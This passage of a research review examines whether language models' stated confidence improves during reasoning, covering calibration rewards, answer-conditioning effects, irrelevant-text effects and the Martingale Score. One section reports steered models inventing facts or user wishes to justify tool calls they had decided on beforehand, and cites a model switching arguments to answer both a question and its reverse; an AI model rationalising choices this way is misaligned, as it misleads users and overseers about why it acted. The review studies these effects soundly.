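The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its chance of being right, p. The expected reward is then p². A model with a 60% chance of being right can expect 0.36 if it states 60%, but only about 0.24 if it states 95%. Since p² increases with p, the model also earns the most by giving the answer that is most likely to be right.

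The reward for correctness is necessary because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating 0% confidence. The type of penalty matters too. A logarithmic penalty is also lowest on average when q = p, but it can grow without limit. With it, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn less on average than one that is certain to be wrong (−0.19 against 0).

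Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested whether the benefit came from the reward or from having the model write an analysis of its own uncertainty after answering:

| Reward in training | Written analysis of uncertainty | ECE on HotpotQA | ECE on six other sets |
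|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | No | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only | Yes | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Correctness and Brier score | No | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Correctness and Brier score | Yes | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Accuracy on HotpotQA was 62–63% in every row. The reward accounted for most of the difference in calibration, and writing about uncertainty helped a little. Outside HotpotQA, ordinary training made calibration worse than in the original model, which had a calibration error of 0.40.

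All four versions still reasoned about the question itself, so the experiment doesn't show how much that reasoning contributed. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) suggests that calibration training mainly improves how a model reports a signal it already has. In its experiments, training moved the model's confidence in wrong answers from high to low without reducing accuracy, and the late layers became better at turning the existing signal into a stated confidence. So a model may state a well-calibrated 95% after a derivation because it has learned to report its confidence, even if the derivation added little.

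*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a model's stated confidence often clusters around a few values, even after training that rewards accurate confidence figures. Adding a supervised training stage before the reward-based training reduced the clustering and lowered calibration error.

### "Will I solve this?" and "Is this answer right?"

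In RLCR, the model states its confidence once, after the answer. Finlay and colleagues distinguish a model's chance of solving a question from the chance that the answer it reached is right, and argue that each estimate needs its own training. Their method, CALIBER, trains a model to state the first before reasoning and the second afterwards, and penalizes the squared error of each. During training, the model attempts every problem 32 times. The target for the first estimate is the share of those attempts that succeed, and the target for the second is 1 if that particular attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails.

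On new mathematics problems, a seven-billion-parameter model using CALIBER had a calibration error of 0.028 on its second confidence estimate, compared with 0.059 for the best competing method that asks for confidence only once. CALIBER's accuracy was about two percentage points below the best. With a 30-billion-parameter model, its calibration error was 0.022. One competitor reached 0.023, but its AUROC was 0.508, close to chance, so it did little more than report its average success rate.

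Finlay and colleagues swapped the two figures' training targets to check whether the targets mattered. The first figure was now trained on the results of single attempts instead of the share of attempts that succeed. This should do it little harm, since single results average out to the same share and are only noisier. The swap could harm the second figure more, because a right and a wrong attempt at the same problem now have the same target, so training no longer rewards the model for telling them apart.

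On the mathematics problems, the smaller model did about equally well with the original and swapped targets, while the larger model did much better with the original ones. On each of three other question sets, both models had lower calibration error with the original targets. On TriviaQA, for example, the larger model's error was 0.111 with the original targets and 0.256 with the swapped ones. A difference in training schedule may explain part of the larger model's advantage with the original targets, because the first training stage lasted 100 steps in CALIBER and apparently 400 in the swapped version.

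Averaged over those three sets, the smaller model's confidence rose by 4.97 percentage points during reasoning when its answer was right, and fell by 3.61 points when it was wrong. The separate results are less tidy. In this table, the average confidence figures combine right and wrong answers in proportion to the model's accuracy:

| Model and questions | Change when right | Change when wrong | Average before | Average after | Accuracy |
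|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GPQA | −6.2 points | −10.2 points | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | +17.1 | +2.7 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | +4.0 | −3.3 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 30B, GPQA | −24.2 | −38.4 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | −10.2 | −36.0 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | −34.4 | −43.4 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

In every row, the change in confidence was 4 to 26 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, although confidence sometimes fell for right answers and sometimes rose for wrong ones. This is good evidence that the second confidence figure depends on something in the particular attempt.

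The average columns are less encouraging. Averaged over all the traces a model might write, the chance that its answer is right equals the chance that it will solve the question. Its average confidence should therefore be the same before and after reasoning. But the larger model starts at almost 0.9 on every set, including SimpleQA, where it gets only 5% of the answers right. Its confidence becomes more accurate during reasoning largely because it started much too high, and it could have started lower without writing a trace.

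Two of Finlay and colleagues' examples show changes in confidence that look warranted. The smaller model gives itself a 20% chance of knowing whose secretary Della Street was. Its confidence rises to 90% when it recalls during the trace that she worked for Perry Mason, the fictional lawyer. In a mathematics problem about the spread of flu, the model starts at 80%, then sets up an equation that has no whole-number solution, although the question requires one. The failed derivation gives it good reason to doubt its guess of 14, and it lowers its confidence to 30%. The right answer is 13.

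### Different training, different timing

A model's confidence is not always more useful after reasoning than before it. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained the same seven-billion-parameter model in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to imitate a stronger model's traces, reinforcement learning rewarded it for right answers, and on-policy distillation had it write its own traces and learn from the stronger model's probabilities for each token.

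They measured confidence by how strongly the model's next-token probabilities favoured a few tokens. This gives a score for ranking questions or traces, not a probability that an answer is right. Before reasoning, they tested how well the score predicted which mathematics problems the model would solve. Afterwards, they took many answers to each problem and compared a vote among all of them with a vote among the 10% whose traces had the highest scores:

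| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all answers vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The model trained with reinforcement learning tended to be more confident about the problems it would fail, so its AUROC was below 0.5. Once it committed to an approach, its confidence became informative, and choosing the most confident traces improved its accuracy. The distilled model's confidence was instead useful early, but later in the trace it was higher on average when the model was heading for a wrong answer. The fine-tuned model's confidence was most useful during reasoning, for deciding which traces to abandon.

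These results come from one base model and cover only mathematics, so other models may behave differently. Token probabilities can also rise because the trace has already named an answer. Even so, trusting the later confidence figure would have helped with one of these models and done harm with another.

### Does backtracking improve confidence or reflect it?

Yoon and colleagues' cuts suggest that exploring alternatives and backtracking make confidence more accurate. But backtracking seldom changes the answer. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues examined traces from three 32-billion-parameter models on five question sets in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026). About 87% of the traces contained only one distinct answer, which the models typically proposed five to nine times before stopping.

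After each proposal, Cheng and colleagues had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They calculated the average difference between its activations at high and low ratings. They could then add this difference to the activations to make the model more confident, or subtract it to make the model less confident.

Raising confidence from the middle of a trace onwards shortened the rest of the trace by about 1,300 tokens on average and removed about four further proposals. Lowering it lengthened the rest by about 2,500 tokens and added nearly five proposals. Accuracy hardly changed in either case. Raising confidence from the beginning was riskier. One model's score on a set of competition problems fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, though most of the loss disappeared when the intervention began only after 5,000 tokens.

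Confidence can therefore affect how much a model backtracks. Cheng and colleagues caution that an artificial push doesn't prove that models normally rely on the same mechanism. Models also sometimes stop without being confident, commenting on how much time they have already spent.

A model can examine its own reasoning more visibly without reasoning better. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares 15,282 reasoning traces from 15 models. Training models to reason made them correct themselves and acknowledge uncertainty more often, but these were not the behaviours most closely associated with right answers. Well-calibrated confidence was one of the best signs that an answer was right, while acknowledging uncertainty often predicted nothing or was associated with wrong answers.

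The improvement in calibration in these findings could have another explanation. A model may be unsure of an answer from the start, and so write "Wait" and consider alternatives. It may then state lower confidence because its own text sounds doubtful. Its stated confidence would reflect its original doubt, and calibration would improve over thousands of questions even if none of the steps had tested the answer. To rule this out, an experimenter has to change the steps of the derivation but keep the signs of doubt.

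## When does reasoning raise confidence without good reason?

When a model's confidence score rises without good reason, the score may only be measuring something different, or the model itself may have changed. A researcher can avoid a misleading score by measuring confidence another way, but a change in the model may also affect what it does next.

### When the number changes its meaning

Suppose the Brazil model has just written "only Colombia and Peru are on the Pacific, so the number is", and a researcher looks up the probability of the next word. "Two" will get nearly 100%, because almost any other word would contradict the sentence. If the model had wrongly included Ecuador in its list, "three" would get nearly 100% for the same reason. The answer token's probability gives some indication of how sure the model is of the count before the trace, but afterwards it mostly reflects how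 well the answer fits the preceding text.

Welch, Konuk and Smith call this *implicit answer conditioning* in *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026). They studied Gemma, InternVL and Qwen models that answer questions about images. In one example, the right answer was 2 inches, but the model answered 3 both with and without reasoning. As its reasoning moved toward 3, the probability of that answer rose sharply and ended higher than it had been without reasoning.

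To compare readings of confidence, Welch and colleagues used the *prediction rejection ratio*. Suppose a user throws away a model's answers one by one, starting with the least confident. The ratio measures how much faster the error rate falls than it would if the user threw answers away at random. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, with the figure before each arrow showing the result without reasoning:

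| Questions | Accuracy | Ranking by answer-token probability | Ranking by agreement across 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 79% → 76% | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.53 → 0.26 |
| General knowledge (OK-VQA) | 56% → 52% | 0.53 → 0.24 | 0.44 → 0.48 |
| Expert-level problems | 38% → 46% | 0.45 → 0.12 | 0.11 → 0.43 |
| Mathematics (MathVista) | 64% → 70% | 0.43 → 0.22 | 0.35 → 0.68 |

With reasoning, answer-token probability became much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, even where the model's accuracy improved. A version of the model trained to reason was even more accurate on MathVista, at 80%, but its answer-token probabilities ranked its answers about as well as chance (0.01).

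Welch and colleagues also tracked how the probability of the model's final answer changed during each MathVista trace, relative to its probability without reasoning. The average rise was nearly the same for right and wrong answers. Some rise for wrong answers is unavoidable with this method, because a model tends to end with an answer whose probability has gone up. Right answers may also start higher and have less room to rise. The drop in the ranking scores is therefore stronger evidence than the similar rises.

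### Hiding the answer

Answer-token probability was higher when the trace mentioned the final answer more often, even when that answer was wrong. The amount of text doesn't explain the rise in confidence, since longer traces went with lower confidence. The link between mentions and probability is only a correlation, and a model that is already sure of an answer might repeat it more.

To test the cause, Welch and colleagues took traces that Qwen3-VL-8B had already written, replaced every mention of its final answer with a mask, and recalculated the probability of that answer. As a control, they masked the same number of randomly chosen tokens instead. They kept the answer itself fixed, so accuracy could not change. The main test used 3,900 OK-VQA questions whose traces mentioned the answer. These are the ranking scores for answer-token probability:

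| What comes before the answer | OK-VQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Complete trace | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Trace with the answer masked | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Trace with random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

On OK-VQA, masking the answer restored nearly all of the score lost when reasoning was added. On MathVista, random masking made the ranking worse, perhaps because it removed parts of the calculation. Masking the answer raised the score above random masking by a similar amount on both sets (0.27 and 0.23), but on MathVista the score was still far below its level without reasoning. Explicit mentions of the answer therefore account for most of the problem on OK-VQA but not on MathVista. A trace can also reveal an answer without stating it. If someone masked "two" in the Brazil trace, "only Colombia and Peru" would still make it easy to predict.

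The effect is extreme when a model answers repeatedly in one conversation. Welch and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B reason about and answer 200 MathVista questions, then repeat this several times with its earlier attempts still in view. After a single round, the probability it assigned to its answers was close to 1. They report that the model became more likely to repeat its earlier answers without becoming more accurate.

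Agreement across samples mostly avoids the problem, because the model writes a new trace for each sample and each trace adds only one vote, however strongly it commits the model to an answer. Reasoning lowered the calibration error of agreement in all 16 combinations of model and question set, but raised that of answer-token probability in 13. Agreement still isn't always reliable, since its ranking score fell on pet breeds.

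*Multiple Choice Questions (2025)* reports that reasoning also made language models more confident in their answers to written questions, and that their confidence rose more when they were wrong. Confidence in wrong answers may have had more room to rise, but calibration also got worse for most of the models.

Changes in uncertainty during a trace can still give some indication of whether the answer is right. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) tracked uncertainty token by token in five small models working on school mathematics and logic puzzles. Uncertainty fell whether the final answer was right or wrong, but in almost all cases it fell less when the answer was wrong. A classifier that used the shape of the decline predicted which answers were right with an AUROC of up to 0.81, though it was near chance for one model on the logic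 puzzles. Most of the useful signal came from uncertainty about the next token rather than about the final answer.

Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning usually improves calibration, but they measured stated confidence, so the results from images don't contradict their finding either. The same reasoning trace can make a model's stated confidence more accurate and its answer-token probability less accurate.

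### Do certain phrases make a model surer?

A model's confidence might also respond to the wording of its trace. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, looked for phrases that have this effect. They collected traces from seven models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions, added "So, the answer is" to each trace, and recorded the probability the model gave to the option it chose. They then used regression to find which phrases of one to five words went with high or low confidence.

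In a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the phrases "options hmm" and "option wait" were associated with higher confidence, while "subtract", "consider" and "really stuck" were associated with lower confidence. Ozaki and colleagues call such phrases superficial cues because people would not expect most of them to matter.

They told each model to avoid the five phrases most associated with high confidence, and in a separate run told it to use them. If the phrases cause overconfidence, avoiding them should reduce calibration error and using them should increase it.

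| Model | ECE: normal | ECE: avoiding | ECE: using | Accuracy: normal | Accuracy: avoiding | Accuracy: using |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen | 0.334 | 0.318 | 0.312 | 63% | 63% | 62% |
| R1 Qwen3 | 0.198 | 0.166 | 0.167 | 76% | 83% | 82% |
| Nemotron | 0.415 | 0.334 | 0.409 | 51% | 55% | 50% |
| Phi-4 | 0.199 | 0.194 | 0.209 | 80% | 73% | 71% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 78% | 80% | 79% |
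| Qwen2.5 | 0.329 | 0.205 | 0.245 | 27% | 50% | 30% |
| Phi-4 mini | 0.285 | 0.128 | 0.132 | 66% | 65% | 25% |

Avoiding the phrases reduced calibration error in six of the seven models, as predicted, but using them also reduced it in five. This does not fit Ozaki and colleagues' claim that using the phrases made the models more overconfident. The clearest counterexample is Phi-4 mini. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the calibration error, so when the model used the phrases, its average confidence was at most 24.5% + 13.2% = 37.7%. Beforehand it was overconfident with an accuracy of 66%, so its average confidence was above 66% and must have fallen by at least 28 percentage points.

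The instruction to avoid the phrases also changed some models' accuracy, and when that happens, a change in calibration error doesn't show what happened to confidence. In a Llama-based version of DeepSeek-R1, which Ozaki and colleagues list among their failures, calibration error fell from 0.245 to 0.079 while accuracy fell from 62% to 25%. Some of the accuracy results are also doubtful. Despite its 72 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 did little better than guessing in the normal condition, which suggests a fault in the set-up. R1 Qwen3's score on one set of 2,985 mathematics questions rose from 85% to exactly 100% when it avoided the five phrases, and it is hard to believe that avoiding them could do this.

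The instruction to avoid the phrases also included a warning that they cause overconfidence. Without that warning, Nemotron's calibration error fell only to 0.404 instead of 0.334, and Phi-4 mini's to 0.196 instead of 0.128. Ozaki and colleagues also had the models avoid random phrases as a control, and calibration got worse in all seven. But avoiding random phrases also cut accuracy by 2 to 47 percentage points, so the control is a poor comparison.

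Their best evidence comes from making the phrases less likely by lowering their tokens' scores during generation, without instructing the model. This reduced calibration error in several models and generally preserved accuracy.

Ozaki and colleagues also argue that the phrases associated with confidence have little to do with accuracy. For R1 Qwen, however, the regression meant to predict accuracy did no better than chance for four of the five phrase lengths. Its weights were zero because it found no pattern, which doesn't show that the phrases are irrelevant.

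The study makes it plausible that wording affects confidence, but it doesn't show that these particular phrases raise it. Yoon and colleagues provide more convincing evidence that wording matters by removing hedging phrases from traces.

### Shakespeare before the algebra

To test whether a change in confidence lacks support, one can keep the derivation fixed and change something irrelevant. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) did this with Shakespeare's plays.

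In the first experiment, five reasoning models attempted difficult problems presented alone, after a long passage of Shakespeare, after an unrelated exchange, or together with a second problem. The models wrote up to 74% less reasoning when other text was present. With Shakespeare in the prompt, GPT-OSS 120B wrote half as much reasoning on olympiad mathematics, and its accuracy fell from 74% to 64%. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 74% less on graduate-level science questions after an unrelated exchange, but its accuracy fell by only about one percentage point.

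Rodionov and colleagues then cut the last 64 tokens from traces that Qwen3-32B had written for mathematics problems. They varied the amount of Shakespeare in the prompt and had the model grade its confidence in each partial solution on a ten-step scale. The table shows the share of traces that received the top grade, "almost certain".

| How the model wrote the trace | Graded without Shakespeare | Graded with 128 tokens of Shakespeare | Graded with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare |
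|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% |
| Problem after Shakespeare | 41.2% | 48.2% | 85.4% |

Each row uses the same traces throughout, so the derivations can't explain the rise in confidence. Shakespeare's plays are not evidence about algebra, so none of the rise is warranted.

The rise in confidence is smaller than it looks. The model nearly always chose one of the top two grades, 80–90% or 90–100%, so moving 28% of the traces up one grade adds only about three percentage points to average confidence. When Rodionov and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 99 instead, the model usually chose 98 or 99, and the share of 99s rose only from 85.9% to 90.4%.

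The loss of discrimination between traces matters more. When the model graded without Shakespeare in the prompt, it gave the top grade 21 percentage points less often to traces it had written after reading Shakespeare than to its other traces, perhaps because the Shakespeare traces contained fewer checks. When it graded with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare in the prompt, the gap shrank to 5 points.

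The irrelevant text also changed what the model did next. When Rodionov and colleagues had the model continue the shortened traces, it finished reasoning within 64 tokens 21% of the time without irrelevant text and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of it. With the irrelevant text, it also wrote "Wait" half as often and "Alternatively" less than a third as often. So the text seems to have affected more than the wording of a confidence report. The experiments on backtracking found that artificially raising a model's confidence makes it check less, but Rodionov and colleagues didn't test whether confidence was the cause here.

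### Choosing first and reasoning afterwards

A model may also become more confident because it has chosen an answer and then written reasons for it. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied this in two small reasoning models in *Therefore I am. I Think*. For each request, the models had to decide whether to call an available tool, such as a program that searches the web.

A simple probe could predict the decision from the model's activations before the model had written any reasoning. Its AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and test set, and above 0.95 in three. The probe's prediction before the reasoning began matched its prediction at the end of the trace more than 80% of the time.

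This doesn't prove that the reasoning had no effect. A model might lean towards a decision at the start, check it properly and usually find no reason to change it. Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore changed the initial leaning. As in the backtracking experiments, they used an average difference in activations, here between cases with and without a tool call. They added it to encourage a call or subtracted it to discourage one. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test set and whether they were encouraging or discouraging a call. A similar change to the activations in an unrelated direction reversed none.

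In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark" when the only tool available was a volume control. Normally the model replied that it couldn't play songs. With the push, it wrote that the tool only changed the volume, then concluded that the user must want the volume set to 100.

Two other language models compared the normal and altered traces and sorted the differences into six types. The two agreed on the type for 161 of the decisions that switched to calling a tool. In 108 of these, they found that the model had invented facts or user wishes to justify the call. In another 48, it had noted an obstacle and dismissed it for a weak reason, as in the song example. When the push was against calling a tool, the traces more often became long and hesitant. One model looking for a hair salon in Pleasanton expressed doubt about whether it also needed the state's name, then gave up on a search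 it would normally have made at once.

The experiment's design partly explains the high proportion of bad reasons. The experimenters pushed models towards tool calls they would not otherwise have made, often when no suitable tool existed, so there may have been no good reasons to find. The pushing also failed to change many decisions. The experiment shows that these models can justify a choice that their reasoning did not produce, but not how often they do so without interference. It also tested actions rather than confidence in factual claims.

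### What is an argument worth if the conclusion came first?

Suppose the Brazil model leans towards "two", and its record on similar questions makes 60% the right confidence at that point. It then writes an argument for "two". How much this should add depends on the false-derivation rate, f, which here is how often the model would have written such an argument if "two" were wrong. If it always argues for "two" when that is right, the formula for apparent derivations gives these results:

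| How often it would argue for "two" if that were wrong | Confidence after the argument |
|---|---|
| Always | 0.60 |
| Half the time | 0.75 |
| One time in ten | 0.94 |

If the model always defends its first choice, the argument adds no evidence and its confidence should stay at 60%. Its initial lean toward "two" may still be good evidence, but the 60% already includes it. A confidence of 95% is justified only if the model abandons "two" at least about 92% of the time when "two" is wrong.

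Considering an objection in the trace doesn't justify more confidence if the model would have dismissed any objection in the same way. In the trace for "play baby Shark", the model mentioned the decisive fact, that the tool couldn't play music, but this made no difference.

An argument can still be good evidence for someone who checks its steps, even if its author chose the conclusion first. Mathematicians often decide which theorem they want before they look for a proof, but this does not weaken a proof that a computer has checked, because the checker would reject a faulty one. Similarly, a user can compare the Brazil model's list of nine countries with a map. If the list is complete and correct about which countries have a coast, the count is two, whether the model made the list to find the answer or to defend it.

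## How can one test whether a change is warranted?

If a reasoner obeys the martingale property, its starting confidence in a claim gives no clue about whether that confidence will rise or fall. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a test that works without knowing which claims are true. For each claim they take the confidence before reasoning, b, and the change afterwards, Δb. They then fit a straight line:

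Δb = M × b + constant.

The slope M is the *Martingale Score*. For n claims, with bars marking averages,

M = Σ(Δbᵢ − Δb̄)(bᵢ − b̄) / Σ(bᵢ − b̄)².

If a reasoner obeys the property, M differs from zero only by chance. A positive M means that claims starting with high confidence tend to gain confidence relative to those starting with low confidence, which He and colleagues call *belief entrenchment*. A negative M means that confidence tends to move back towards the middle, which suggests overreaction.

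He and colleagues had six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, reason step by step about three kinds of question:

- forecasts from the sites Metaculus and Polymarket, about events after the models' training data ended
- opinions that users of the Reddit forum ChangeMyView had posted for others to challenge
- whether a machine-learning conference would accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews

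The models couldn't look anything up while they reasoned. Each worked under three conditions: no system prompt, a system prompt to consider that it might be wrong, and a system prompt to argue only for its existing belief. GPT-4o then read the reasoning and gave a probability after each step.

The score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and kind of question, and significantly so in 48. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.103 for opinions and 0.086 for paper reviews. These figures are for a single step of reasoning, so the effect can compound over several steps. With a score of 0.037 at each of ten steps, two claims that start 0.2 apart would finish 0.29 apart. The prompt that encouraged self-criticism barely helped.

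The average for paper reviews seems to count negative scores as positive. If the scores keep their signs, the average is 0.057. All three negative scores came from paper reviews where the prompt told models to argue only for their existing belief, which is strange for a measure of entrenchment.

Higher Martingale Scores went with worse forecasts. When the Martingale Score was near zero, the Brier score was slightly below 0.25, the score a forecaster gets by always saying 50%. When the Martingale Score was about 0.04, the forecasts were worse than always saying 50%. He et al. conclude that entrenchment harms accuracy, but they compared the Brier score with the absolute value of the Martingale Score, so overreaction would count against a model too. They did not establish the same link for paper reviews.

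### Whose confidence does the judge report?

GPT-4o was instructed to give its own belief "as an independent third-party observer", so its figures show how far the text would persuade a reader, which may differ from how sure the reasoning model was. Two people who rated some of the same steps agreed fairly well with GPT-4o (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72), but they were also outside readers.

The judge also received the whole trace at once and filled in all the figures together, so it could see how the argument ended even though it was instructed to base each figure only on the steps so far. Suppose this shifts each figure a tenth of the way towards the next one, and the real changes between steps have half the variance of the starting figures. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) A reasoner that satisfies the martingale property perfectly would then score about 0.045,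 which would be enough to explain the average score on forecasts.

An experimenter can avoid both problems by asking the reasoning model itself, and by stopping the trace before each reading.

### Good and bad reasoners with the same score

Even with perfect readings, good reasoning can produce a high score. Imagine an underconfident reasoner that gives every claim a probability of either 0.6 or 0.4, when 80% of the claims in the first group and 20% of those in the second are true. It then reasons flawlessly and becomes certain of the right answer in every case, so its average confidence rises from 0.6 to 0.8 in the first group and falls from 0.4 to 0.2 in the second. The groups' starting confidence differs by 0.2 and their average changes differ by 0.4, so the score is 0.4 divided by 0.2, or 2, which is about twenty times the average for opinions on ChangeMyView.

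Three other reasoners also start at 0.6 and 0.4, but their starting figures are calibrated. One becomes entrenched and moves to 0.8 and 0.2 whatever the truth is. Another tosses a coin for each claim and moves up or down by 0.2. The third adds 0.1 to every figure.

| Reasoner | Martingale Score | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timid, then finds the truth | 2 | 0.20 | 0 |
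| Entrenched | 2 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Adds 0.1 to everything | 0 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The best reasoner and the entrenched one get the same score, and two reasoners whose changes have no support also pass. The coin-tosser passes because nobody can predict the coin. The last reasoner clearly violates the martingale property, but it passes because a uniform rise in confidence changes only the constant of the fitted line and leaves the slope at zero. This gap is serious because a uniform rise is exactly what one would expect if writing any argument made a model surer.

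Economists have a related test. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) explains that a Bayesian's expected *movement* must equal the expected fall in uncertainty. For a single claim, movement is the squared change in confidence, and uncertainty is p(1 − p). A reasoner that starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.89 with probability 0.45, or to 0.18 otherwise, passes because its expected movement and expected fall in uncertainty are both 0.124. This test also uses only the confidence figures, and it also flags the first two reasoners in the table and passes the other two.

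Truth labels solve the problem. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) borrows a regression from research on human forecasters and uses it to compare each forecast's final error with the latest revision. If upward revisions tend to leave the forecast too high, the forecaster is overreacting. For true-or-false claims, the error is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the final confidence. The timid reasoner's slope is 0, because it makes no errors after reasoning. The entrenched reasoner and the coin-tosser both have a slope of −1, meaning that each revision was entirely a mistake. The reasoner that adds 0.1 makes the same revision every time, so it has no slope, but its average error of −0.1 shows that its final confidence is too high on average.

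### Noise that looks like a change of mind

Random error in the readings creates a different problem. Suppose a model's real confidence varies across claims with a variance of 0.04, and each reading adds random error with a variance of 0.01. If the model's confidence never changes, the expected score is

M = −0.01 / (0.04 + 0.01) = −0.2.

When a first reading of the model's confidence happens to be too high or too low, the next one will usually move back in the other direction, so the model appears to overreact even though its confidence hasn't changed.

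Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) derived this bias and a correction for it in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*. The correction replaces b in part of the formula with an earlier reading, whose random error is unrelated to the current one's. In a test on a simulated ideal reasoner with noisy readings, the uncorrected score was −0.035, which would wrongly suggest overreaction, and the corrected score was 0.002, indistinguishable from zero.

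They then applied it to five language models that were choosing which proteins, catalysts or reaction conditions to test next. The corrected scores were still negative, so these models overreacted instead of entrenching. This doesn't contradict He and colleagues, because the models in the chemistry study received new experimental results at every step. But it does mean we shouldn't assume that a model errs in the same direction when reasoning as when learning from data.

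Independent noise lowers the score, so it can't explain why He and colleagues found so many positive scores. If anything, the noise hid some entrenchment.

For a simple before-and-after comparison, the experimenter can take two readings, b₁ and b₂, in separate conversations before the model reasons. The corrected score is the covariance of b₂ with the change from b₁ to the final reading, divided by the covariance of b₂ with b₁. The regression of errors on revisions needs similar care, because random error in the final reading also lowers its slope.

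### Claims with known answers

A better experiment would use claims whose truth follows from facts that the model demonstrably has, such as the count of Brazil's Pacific neighbours. It could go as follows:

1. Ask the model about each fact separately, in several wordings. Keep only the claims for which it gets every fact right every time.
2. Have a short program work out which claims are true. Include as many false ones ("exactly three") as true ones ("exactly two").
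3. With reasoning off, ask how likely each claim is to be true.
4. Ask the model to work out whether the claim is true, and save the trace.
5. In a new conversation, give the model the claim and the trace, but not its earlier figure, and ask for its confidence again.

Both figures then concern the same claim, unlike the two that CALIBER trains separately.

The test must include false claims because average confidence in true claims should rise both when a model reasons well and when it tends to agree with any claim. Presenting each claim together with its negation gives a further check. If a model ends up with 0.9 confidence in both "exactly two" and "not exactly two", at least one figure is far too high. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) gives an example of how this can happen, in which a model switched arguments to justify answering "No" to both a question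 and its reverse.

One question format isn't enough to measure a model's confidence. When Ghosh and colleagues asked models for their confidence in two formats, the answers correlated at only 0.126, far below the 0.6 they had set as the minimum for a stable measurement. Combining several formats works better, at least with strong models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models cases such as whether a patient had kidney disease, with 16 questions about each. The models had to give a probability for some questions and make a decision or a bet for others. Smolin and Wilder then inferred a single number for each case and used it to predict the model's answers to questions they had held back. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order about 80–95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable.

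Smolin and Wilder also inferred the number separately in continuations that branched off after some initial reasoning, and found that it changed meaningfully as the model deliberated. This suggests that reasoning can change more than the answer to one confidence question, but it doesn't show whether the change is an improvement.

### How much does the number move on its own?

Before attributing a change in a model's confidence to reasoning, an experimenter has to know how much its stated confidence varies without any new reasoning. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, using DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. They kept each model's answers to 99 trivia questions fixed and asked for its confidence again in different words, for instance by asking for the probability that the answer was wrong. The stated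 confidence moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and 4–9% of the figures crossed a threshold of 0.8. The study is small, since 4% of 99 questions is about four, but it shows that a rise from 0.60 to 0.66 on one claim may not reflect any reasoning.

Repeating the same question word for word also gives different answers. In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026), the standard deviation of a model's repeated ratings ranged from 0.021 to 0.127. Both extremes came from Claude, on different sets of questions, so a noise estimate from one test can't be assumed to apply to another. A standard deviation of 0.1 gives the variance of 0.01 in the example above, so a false score of −0.2 is realistic.

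*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends testing how answers vary both when the same prompt is repeated and when it is reworded. It warns that repetition is still necessary at temperature 0, a setting that is supposed to remove randomness from the choice of tokens.

The repeats should take place in separate conversations. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly answer the same multiple-choice question with its earlier answers in view. Its average probabilities for the options drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The model received no argument or evidence between answers, so a second reading in the same conversation could show a change unrelated to reasoning.

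Averaging over many claims reduces noise. If each reading has a spread of 0.1, the difference between two readings has a spread of about 0.14, but the average difference over 400 claims has a spread of only 0.007. An average rise of 0.03 would stand out clearly. Averaging doesn't remove a systematic effect of wording, so the experimenter should use the same mix of wordings before and after the derivation.

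### Changing what the model reads

If the change is larger than the noise, the experimenter can then investigate which part of the trace produced it by replacing the model's own trace with different text and repeating the final reading.

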